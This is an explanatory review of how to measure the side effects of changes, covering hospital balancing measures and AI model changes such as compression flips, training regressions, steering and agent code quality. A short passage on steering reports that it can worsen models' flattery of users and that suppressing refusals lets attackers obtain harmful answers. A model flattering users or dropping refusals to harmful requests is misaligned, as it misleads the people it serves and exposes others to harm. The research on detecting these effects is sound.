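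A team that used the categories as a checklist could easily miss some side effects, such as burden shifting, which has no category of its own. The retailer's extra phone calls are an indirect labour cost, which belongs under operational monitoring, while the customers' wasted time fits better under human factors. If the team gave each category to a different department, it might find that nobody was adding up the total burden.

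Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the excerpts from the papers, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The difference could also reflect who attended the workshops. More than half the attendees at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and the other roles they could choose were all for organisations that build, host, distribute or evaluate AI systems, with no separate role for customers or patients.

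Many of the problems attendees raised were practical. Some said it is often unclear what to monitor, and asked whether anyone had established a baseline. Others wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Attendees also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that a company using another firm's model may not see how that firm handles its data.

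These are records of opinion, and the hosts worked from written notes, not recordings. The field has also changed since spring 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. But the attendees' questions about baselines and responsibility apply to almost any side-effect metric. An academic in the Scottish study also raised the problem of baselines, saying that teams do not often notice unexpected effects and, when they do, tend to wish they had data on them from the start.

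### A procedure for choosing what to measure

No single source sets out a full method, but their recommendations and complaints suggest one with six steps:

1. Trace what the change consumes or displaces, such as time, beds, attention or space in a reply.
2. List everyone who could lose as a result, including people outside the team's own area.
3. Choose a measurement close to each likely loss.
4. Record a baseline before the change begins, and write down what the team expects to happen.
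5. Name the person who will act on a bad reading, and agree what that person may do.
6. Set a date, with time and money attached, to look for losses that nobody predicted.

One focus-group participant described a maternity case that shows the value of the first two steps. Hospitals began inducing labour at 40 weeks to prevent stillbirths. Inductions take up beds, and women with a serious medical need for one could not get a place because women without that need had filled the schedule. A team that had listed what each induction uses would have had a reason to track waiting times for urgent inductions. Its monitoring would also have had to include women the programme never enrolled.

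For the third and fifth steps, *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a proposal for reducing unnecessary medical scans, offers a useful model. It divides the work into decisions and assigns each one a responsible person, an indicator of success and a balancing measure. When a doctor decides whether to request a scan, the indicator is the share of requests that follow guidelines. The balancing measure covers urgent scans, delayed diagnoses and unplanned return visits among patients whose scans the doctor put off. It tracks the harm closely because it follows the patients the decision affects. A hospital-wide count of late diagnoses would include many patients the policy didn't affect, and could hide the harm.

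Writing down expectations matters because people find it hard to reconstruct them later. *Effectiveness of de-implementation strategies for low-value prescribing in secondary care* reviewed 11 studies of attempts to stop hospital doctors prescribing drugs of little benefit. Many of the studies left unclear whether a difference between the groups was desirable, and even more left unclear whether anyone had expected it. A team can also learn from a wrong prediction. If the retailer predicts no change in phone calls and then receives 1,000 more, it knows that it has misunderstood how customers use the assistant.

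*The unintended consequences of COVID-19 mitigation measures matter* recommends making unintended consequences an explicit objective from the outset, because researchers otherwise tend to study them only if time and money remain at the end. They can look for these consequences largely by talking to people. In the Delphi study, 86% of panellists supported using qualitative evidence, such as interviews, to judge side effects. Interviews are particularly useful because staff and patients can describe problems that nobody has collected numbers on.

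### Diabetes care

Suppose a health system rewards its clinics for lowering the blood sugar of patients with diabetes. Clinics usually measure this with the A1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, so the reward makes sense for most patients. But stronger treatment also raises the risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can cause confusion and loss of consciousness. Patients already at high risk of hypoglycaemia, such as frail older people who take insulin, are the most likely to be harmed.

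The clinics therefore need a measure of overtreatment. *Balancing measures* (Aron, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) uses the share of high-risk patients whose A1c is below 7%. The measure costs little because clinics already run this test, but a low A1c indicates a risk of injury rather than an actual injury.

A count of emergency visits would measure the harm more directly. NCQA, a US body that sets quality measures for health plans, has such a measure, *Emergency Department Visits for Hypoglycemia in Older Adults With Diabetes (EDH)*. The American College of Physicians (ACP), a doctors' association, does not support it. In *Emergency Department Visits for Hypoglycemia in Older Adults with Diabetes* (2024), ACP objects that the measure has no testing data, that such visits appear to be rare, and that hypoglycaemia often results from a patient's other characteristics rather than from treatment.

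Rare events are hard for a small clinic to track. If 1% of its 200 high-risk patients visit an emergency department each year, it should expect two visits, and a rise to four could easily be chance. Such a clinic would do better to track A1c routinely and review each emergency visit individually.

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides healthcare to US veterans, has tried to reduce overtreatment. Aron and colleagues compared about 172,000 of its high-risk patients in 2013 with about 167,000 in 2016. At the average facility, the share of patients who were overtreated, with a very low A1c, fell from 40.3% to 37.75%. The share who were undertreated, with an A1c above 9%, rose from 10.3% to 11.0%.

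When a side-effect metric becomes a target, it needs a side-effect metric of its own. For example, a hospital scored on avoiding overtreatment may start to undertreat. Fairview Health Services, a US hospital group, raised this problem in a public comment on ONC's *PCQM 714*, a proposed hospital measure of very low blood sugar. Fairview had used a similar measure for over a decade and found it very useful, but warned that a hospital could improve its score by letting patients' blood sugar run too high. It wanted the measure paired with one of overall blood sugar control.

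The veterans' data also show why each facility needs its own baseline and someone responsible for acting on it. In 2013, the overtreated share ranged from 26.4% to 58.2% across facilities. Undertreatment rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but the change at individual facilities ranged from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 7.2. A national manager who saw only the average might reasonably do nothing, even though the head of the worst-affected facility would have good reason to investigate. A later search for surprises could include asking patients about episodes of low blood sugar that they treated at home, since these never appear in hospital records.

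The effort to reduce overtreatment may not have caused the rise in undertreatment, because Aron and colleagues had no comparison group and something else may have changed between 2013 and 2016. They did find that facilities with less overtreatment tended to have more undertreatment (a correlation of −0.65), as one would expect if some facilities treat all their patients less intensively than others do. Whatever the cause, the health system cannot tell from the two rates alone whether 25 fewer overtreated patients are worth 7 more undertreated ones. It would also need to know how much harm each group suffers.

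### The cost of too many metrics

Measuring more is the obvious response, because each extra metric covers another possible loss. The kidney injuries came to light only because somebody had data on a harm that the infection programme did not target. Balancing measures can also win over sceptical staff. In the Delphi study, 86% of panellists considered staff engagement an important reason to evaluate side effects, and 85% said the same of reducing resistance to change. Toma and colleagues suggest that this benefit arises even if the measurements lead to no change in the programme. That seems doubtful over the long run, because staff who report a problem every month and see no response will probably stop taking the measurements seriously.

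False alarms increase with the number of metrics. If a team checks each metric monthly, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 4 metrics will produce two or three false alarms a year and 40 will produce 24. Stricter thresholds would reduce these numbers, but the team would miss some real losses. If every alarm takes half a day to investigate, a team with 40 metrics will spend 12 working days a year on false alarms, and people may begin to ignore the metrics.

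Collecting data for side-effect metrics also takes time, which can itself cause harm. A geriatric care provider in the Scottish study said that time spent on data is time not spent on patients, and complained that measures pile up while nothing changes. The burden was heavy in Scottish hospitals because clinical staff collected most of the data by hand. *Incentivizing performance in health care* lists 48 unintended consequences of performance measurement, and administrative burden and reduced morale were among the most prominent in its own interviews.

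The retailer could easily make this mistake. To find out how much work the assistant creates, it might ask staff to spend two minutes logging each of the 3,000 tickets that reach them. That would take 6,000 minutes a month, more than the 5,000 extra minutes it was trying to explain. Logging one ticket in ten would take 600 minutes and still provide 300 records. Using existing phone records would take even less time, though they might not show why the customer called.

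Asking experts to rate possible metrics does not shorten the list enough. In *Developing outcome, process and balancing measures for an emergency department longitudinal patient monitoring system*, a panel considered 103 measures and agreed that 69 were important, but the final set contained only 12. Similarly, Toma and colleagues' panel reached consensus on 14 of the 19 reasons for evaluation that the paper lists. Panellists can call everything important because they don't have to give anything up to rate a metric highly. A team would learn more by giving them a fixed number of staff hours to divide among the candidate metrics.

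Teams should first drop any metric that nobody would act on, whatever the reading. Dropping a metric just because it has shown no harm for a year is riskier, since some of the worst harms are rare. Teams can review each rare harm as it occurs and keep routine measurement for harms that are common enough to measure this way.

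## Controlled comparisons of a model before and after a change

A developer can put the same question to a model before and after a change. The model's first answer does not affect its second, so a developer who keeps everything else fixed can attribute any differences to the change or to chance. A hospital cannot compare an old rule with a new one this way, because it cannot treat the same patient under both.

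Suppose the retailer wants to cut its computing bill by running a compressed version of its assistant. Staff put the same 1,000 hard questions to both versions, and each version gets 800 right:

| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Original wrong** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Accuracy has not changed, even though 60 answers have gone from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Researchers call these changes flips, and the 120 flips here make up 12% of the answers. The 60 improvements do not help a customer who asks a question that the assistant used to get right and now gets wrong.

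Using the same questions also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose instead that 90 answers changed from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, so that accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. If staff had tested each version on its own set of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 0.6, so the result would be compatible with no loss. With the same questions for both versions, the interval runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a fall of 0.6. It is narrower because differences in difficulty between two sets of questions no longer add noise to the comparison.

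### Why gains and losses cancel

The term "flips" comes from research on model compression. The most common compression method, quantization, stores each of a model's internal numbers with fewer bits. Another method, pruning, deletes some of the numbers or whole layers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

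Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between gains and losses by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities the model gives its two most likely options. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one large model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression adds a little noise to these probabilities, which changes wrong answers more easily because their margins are smaller. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If those 53 moved at random to one of the other three options, about 18 would become right. In practice more do, because the right answer is often the model's second choice.

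A flip rate measures how much two versions differ, whether the new one is better or worse. Half the flips in the retailer's table are improvements. The rate of changes from right to wrong, which some researchers call negative flips, is therefore the better side-effect metric. The full rate still matters when people depend on the old behaviour, for example when staff have learned which answers to double-check. A high full rate can also be a sign of damage that a multiple-choice test misses. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4.

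A team without a reliable answer key can still count how many answers changed and measure how far the model's probabilities moved. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared two measures of that movement across 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so a shift from 60/40 to 45/55 between two options gives 0.15. Averaged over a text, it closely matched the share of positions at which the model's top choice of next token (a word or part of a word) changed. Compression reports more often give KL divergence. In 11% of comparisons between compressed models tested on different texts, KL divergence gave the better score to the model that changed more decisions, against 1% for total variation. These are single-token decisions, however, and a changed word may leave the meaning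 of an answer intact.

### The noise floor

Some answers change even when nobody alters the model. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how many. They used two models that choose from a fixed list of options, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each faced the same 2,400 questions under various conditions:

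| What changed | Decisions changed, smaller model | Decisions changed, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Different software for running the model | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Eight questions processed together, not one | 8 | 15 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

The effect of 4-bit quantization was clearly larger than the others. The 8-bit results were harder to interpret, because one 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit version changed 20. A team that had never restarted an unchanged model would probably attribute all 21 changes to compression.

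In a no-change control, the team runs the original version twice and varies whatever else will differ in the real comparison. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests a small compressed model and, as a control, reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and orderings. If a model's words are chosen partly at random, the team also needs to run each question several times.

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran a larger comparison on 31,275 questions. The 4-bit version of the bigger model got only six fewer right than the original, although 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. Blagojevich and Sunderland also count changes from one wrong answer to another, which brings their total to about 1,000. Dutta and colleagues leave those changes out, so the two papers' flip rates are not directly comparable.

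Teams with little time for review can start with close calls, where the original model only narrowly favored one answer. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies compressed reward models, which predict the answer a person would prefer. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips occurred in comparisons whose original margin was less than twice the typical size of the compression noise. But *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which tests image-recognition models converted to run on other devices, found that margins could be used to locate flips only where the conversion had preserved accuracy. A team that reviews only close calls also cannot report the flip rate among them as the rate for all questions.

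### Uneven losses from compression

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, asked which knowledge a model loses. They applied 11 compression methods to three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known the subject is. To compare groups that start at different levels, they use a retention shift:

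Retention shift = (group accuracy after ÷ group accuracy before − overall accuracy after ÷ overall accuracy before) × 100

Suppose accuracy on famous subjects falls from 45% to 36%, and on obscure ones from 15% to 13.5%. The model keeps 80% of its accuracy on the famous subjects and 90% on the obscure ones. If the groups are the same size, it keeps 82.5% overall, so the shifts are −2.5 points for famous subjects and +7.5 points for obscure ones. The negative shift is smaller because most of the right answers are about famous subjects, so the overall figure is closer to theirs.

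On PopQA, almost every combination of model and method showed this pattern. The shifts stayed within 5.3 points for three common 4-bit methods and were largest for a kind of pruning that deletes a fixed number of values from each small block. With that pruning, models kept 23 to 40 points more of their accuracy on obscure subjects than they did overall, and 4 to 14 points less on famous ones. Models still answered more questions correctly about famous subjects than about obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of factual questions.

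This seems to contradict earlier research. Wu and colleagues describe work by Hooker and colleagues in 2020 and Tran and colleagues in 2022 as showing that compression consistently adds errors for underrepresented groups. Part of the difficulty with such comparisons is that "suffers most" can mean several things, as these invented figures show:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of right answers lost | Growth in errors |
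|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 90% | 80% | 10 | 11% | 100% |
| Rare cases | 40% | 32% | 8 | 20% | 13% |

Accuracy on the common cases falls by more points, and their errors double, but the rare cases lose a larger share of their original accuracy. The drop in points better shows how many more people will get a wrong answer, while the share lost is more useful for judging how much of an already poor service remains. A team should report the accuracies before and after the change so that readers can calculate both.

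The choice of measure cannot explain the PopQA result, though. Famous subjects began with higher accuracy and lost a larger share of it, so they must also have lost more points. A likelier explanation is that "rare" refers to obscure facts in PopQA but elsewhere to groups of people with few examples in the training data. A model may also get some obscure questions right by guessing, for instance by inferring a nationality from a name. Such guesses could survive compression better than memorised facts, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

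They did find that even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of the previously right PopQA answers wrong. (Their printed formula divides by all questions in a group, but they also report losses of 85% to 99% under severe compression. Those are possible only as shares of the answers that had been right, because one of the models began with 26% accuracy.)

### Confidence and bias after compression

New errors do less damage when the model shows low confidence in them, because a person can then check them. Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer, adjusted to match how often answers at each confidence level were right. Under mild and moderate compression, the median confidence on newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6, well above the model's 26% accuracy before compression. A retailer that sent only its assistant's least confident answers to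 staff would therefore miss many of these errors.

Expected calibration error, the standard measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was misleading here. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. It tended to improve under compression, and improved most when the model had collapsed. A model that gets everything wrong with zero confidence has a perfect score, so calibration error is useful only alongside accuracy.

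Averages can also hide changes in bias. Wu and colleagues counted how often a model preferred the stereotypical answer on a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. One 3-bit method raised this rate by about 6 points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women, so the overall rate barely changed. In another case, the overall rate fell by 2.2 points while the rate for the word "secretary" fell by 53. Estimates for such small subgroups are very uncertain, but even the smallest fall in the interval for "secretary" (14 to 78 points) was larger than the overall fall.

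### What training narrows

Compressing a model should not change its behaviour, so any changed answer is suspect. A developer who trains a model wants some of its behaviour to change, and has to decide in advance what else should stay the same. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) defines a hidden regression as a gain in the target ability together with a loss, beyond a set tolerance, in a protected ability.

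One ability that developers may want to protect is producing varied solutions. They often check for it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. The reasoning is that a model that has discarded alternative approaches should gain less from extra attempts. But if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This formula does not account for variety among solutions. Two models that each solve a problem half the time both have a pass@8 of 99.6%, even if one always solves it the same way and the other has five different solutions.

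Rath, Dandekar and colleagues showed in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) that this matters in practice. They trained a small open model on school mathematics in two ways. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model on the shortest of its own correct solutions. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards attempts that score better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The table gives averages over three training runs with each method. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options.

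| | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy of each next token | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in entropy of final answers | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| Change in number of different answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

All three diversity measures rose under one method and fell under the other, while pass@8 and pass@32 could not tell the methods apart.

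Some of this difference is a by-product of accuracy. Each problem has one right answer, so a model that gets more attempts right has fewer chances to give different answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap in variety shrank to between 2% and 3%. Among right solutions, however, GRPO's wording was still about 15% less varied, and cutting all the solutions to the same length hardly reduced the gap. The retailer should check its own metrics for the same problem, because a count of different replies will probably fall as the assistant becomes more accurate, even if nothing of value is lost.

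The study also shows why a comparison needs the starting model. On harder problems, GRPO made no clear difference compared with the model before training, while the other method made it 3 to 3.5 points worse over one, two or four attempts. Comparing only the two trained models would have shown GRPO ahead on the first attempt, but not that the other method had lowered performance.

GRPO may not always reduce variety. Rath and colleagues cite work in which it raised token entropy in models about five times larger. Less variety is also not always a loss. Customers with the same refund question should get the same answer, but someone who asks for ten party ideas wants ten different ones.

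Training can also remove behaviour that people may later ask for. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to prefer that side by default, as intended, but with more training they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and kept most of the default preference.

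A before-and-after test should cover what a model can do on request as well as what it does unprompted. Suppose that, after a change, a retailer's assistant stops quoting the returns policy in its refusals. If it can still quote the right clause when a supervisor asks, a new instruction may fix the problem. Otherwise, the retailer may have to retrain it.

The timing of the "after" test matters too. In one of Lin's training runs, a model's success rate on programming tasks rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. A developer who tested only at step 50 would have missed the drop.

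### Side effects of steering

Developers usually steer a model by adding or removing a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to some behaviour. Steering needs little or no training, and developers can switch it on and off, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three open models, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas of safety. They report two quantities:

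Effectiveness = average of (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before), over the target datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²), over all other datasets

A rise from 80% to 90% on the target closes half the remaining gap, so the effectiveness is 0.5. The second formula squares the changes so that gains and losses don't cancel. If the score rises by 10 points on one dataset and falls by 10 on another, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10 points. Two rises of 10 points also give an entanglement of 10 points. Like a flip rate, entanglement shows how much changed but not whether the change was harmful, so readers also need the separate results for each dataset.

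Those results were very uneven. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, while social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, worsened by up to 76%. A team that reran only its reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects. Suppressing refusals, which tests how easily attackers can make a model answer harmful requests, affected nearly every other area. Steering models away from making up facts shifted one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right, so a team can't rely on results from someone else's model.

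Steering a model only on prompts that resemble the target cases reduced the side effects of suppressing refusals without making the steering less effective. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it should not have.

Measuring every possible side effect takes a lot of work. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) maps side effects to test whether developers can predict them. The researchers steered three open models towards each of about 50 behaviours and had another language model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect. Many of these were versions of the same trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which accounted for about 64% of the variation. A team may therefore need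 far fewer than 67 metrics, although about half the side effects remained after the researchers removed this shared pattern.

Checking whether two behaviours have similar directions inside a model cannot predict side effects in general, because similarity is symmetric, while a side effect can depend on which behaviour is steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering towards each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

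Ong and colleagues instead used ordinary, unsteered text to learn two things: how a disturbance at one layer of the model carries through to a later layer, and what each behaviour looks like there. The forecast is the overlap between the two:

Predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering direction, W is the learned map from one layer to the other, and rⱼ is the pattern that indicates behaviour j. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. The forecast was worse at predicting the size of effects, and knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better way to identify the largest ones.

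These forecasts can help a team decide what to test first, but they cannot replace the test, because at least a fifth of the strongest predictions get the direction wrong. The scores behind the forecasts may also be unreliable. A second language model agreed closely with the judge, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

### Consistency as a measure of brittleness

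The retailer measured brittleness by comparing accuracy on original and reworded questions. That comparison leaves out a related problem, that a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It has 136 families of four easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each family has an original and three variants that change names, order or appearance but keep the task the same. Eighteen models tried each prompt six times.

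If a model gets c of its six attempts right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. A prompt with five right attempts out of six scores 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four prompts, which is the chance that all 16 attempts, four per prompt, succeed. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 attempts right scores 33% on that family, although its ordinary accuracy is 96%.

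| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Nearly every model solved at least one prompt in every family, so few of the failures reflect a complete inability to do the task.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the same models with less reasoning before each answer, a change that a company might make to save money. On Gemini 4 Carbon, this lowered single-try accuracy from 95.6% to 90.9%, and the share of families with all 16 attempts correct from 80.5% to 63.1%. The model could still solve every family at least once. Most of the drop in the 16-attempt score was in mathematical and rule-following tasks, where it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. In visual tasks, it fell by only 3.1 points.

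About half the shortfall in the 16-attempt score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can help with occasional failures, but not with prompts that the model always gets wrong.

Some of the gap may come from harder variants rather than brittleness. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and did well on the other three prompts. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the originals, and on one attempt each, so their results don't show whether people would also find that variant difficult or how a person would score over 16 attempts. They also kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests.

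The number of attempts to require depends on how the model will be used. A customer who asks one question cares about single-try accuracy. An automated process that calls a model 16 times and needs every answer to be right would succeed 44% of the time at 95% accuracy per call, if the errors were independent. A team should decide whether it wants consistency or variety before it reads either metric, because a model that always repeats one right solution scores perfectly on consistency and badly on variety.

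### Small models, few runs and unlisted behaviours

Apart from *Humanity's First Exam*, most of this evidence comes from open models that are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Wu, Rath, Siu, Ong and their colleagues all used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Outside researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to compress or steer it, and the leading companies do not release them. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flip fewer answers, though still a noticeable number, so the methods should carry over to larger models better than the percentages do. The companies could run the same comparisons on their own models.

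Few researchers can afford to repeat training many times, but runs of the same method with different random choices produce different models, and testing one model on more questions does not show how the others would behave. If two methods had the same effect and each was run three times, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that all three runs of either method scored higher than all three runs of the other. Rath and colleagues found a gap much wider than the spread between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, their checks on right and wrong answers rest on only two runs per method.

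The paired design produces a list of the answers that changed, so with little extra work it can reveal some harms that nobody thought to measure. If the retailer's staff read the 60 answers that went from right to wrong, they may notice that most involve gift cards, or that the assistant now promises refunds it cannot give. They will still miss any change in how the assistant answers types of questions that were not among the original 1,000.

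## Tests of whether people can still understand the output

A change to a model can make its output harder to understand without changing any of its answers, so comparing answers before and after the change would miss the loss. For example, two programs may pass the same tests even though one is much harder for a programmer to follow, and somebody has to examine the code to notice the difference. Researchers have built metrics of how understandable the output is, both for the code that AI agents write and for the reasoning that models write before they answer.

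A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits programs by itself. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) prove that extra tests of a program's output cannot ensure that the code is well organised, because such tests rule out programs that behave wrongly but treat all correct programs alike. Suppose that half of an agent's programs behave correctly, and that 20% of all its programs are both correct and well organised. A program that passes even a perfect set of tests then has only a 40% chance of being well organised.

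### Code that agents have to extend

Poor organisation matters most when somebody has to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes agents extend their own work. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. At later checkpoints it has to add support for other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it.

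At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses how to organise it. Hidden tests then score correctness and separate metrics score the code's structure, but the agent sees neither result.

The first metric, erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Its cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it: a function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple "if" or loop adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with length:

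Mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Here is the calculation for a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only function A is above the threshold, so erosion is 96 ÷ 128, or 0.75. In a program this small, the threshold makes the score sensitive to minor edits. If a programmer removed two branches from function A, its complexity would be 10 and erosion would drop to zero.

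The second metric measures unnecessary code:

Verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines

Software finds the wasteful lines by looking for known patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.40.

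### How the code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written two nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options, without moving the shared steps into a separate function. This kind of copying explains most of the growth in verbosity, since duplication rose by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

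Some decline is normal in any program that people keep extending, so these figures need a comparison. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

| | Human projects | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 53% | 77% |

The difference in levels is convincing. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program, and popularity does not explain the difference, since hobby projects scored about the same as major frameworks. Agents' erosion also grew faster, by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint compared with 0.5 points per sampled version for the median human project. This difference is harder to judge because a checkpoint always adds a feature, whereas two sampled versions of a human project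 may differ by a corrected typo or by months of work.

The agents also had little reason to write maintainable code. Their standard instructions required only a program that met the specification, while people who maintain a project usually expect to work on it again. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other sets of instructions on three models, one listing bad habits to avoid and the other requiring a written plan before any code.

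Both sets of instructions lowered erosion and verbosity from the start. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code still got worse at about the same rate as without the instructions, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the two metrics, although one model improved over its runs when it had the list. At that rate, an initial improvement of 20 points would disappear after about 15 checkpoints. Problems in the benchmark have at most eight checkpoints, so the better instructions help throughout, but a company that changes its software every week could lose the benefit within months.

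The instructions also raised spending per checkpoint by 12% on average. GPT-5.5 fully solved fewer of the 196 checkpoints with the list of bad habits (18) than with the standard instructions (29).

### Newer models

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, included several newer models by late November 2026. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
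|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GLM 5.3, extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Verbosity and erosion scores have diverged. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is less verbose than the average human project's, but its erosion is still well above the human average and slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. Extra effort seems to improve structure, since Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, at about four times the cost per checkpoint. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code still gets worse at the same rate.

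### Giving agents the metric

An agent can keep erosion from getting worse if it receives the measurements while it works. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a short report after each turn in which they changed code. The report listed every changed function with a complexity above 6, with an instruction to simplify it. A comparison group received the same general instructions just as often, but without the measurements.

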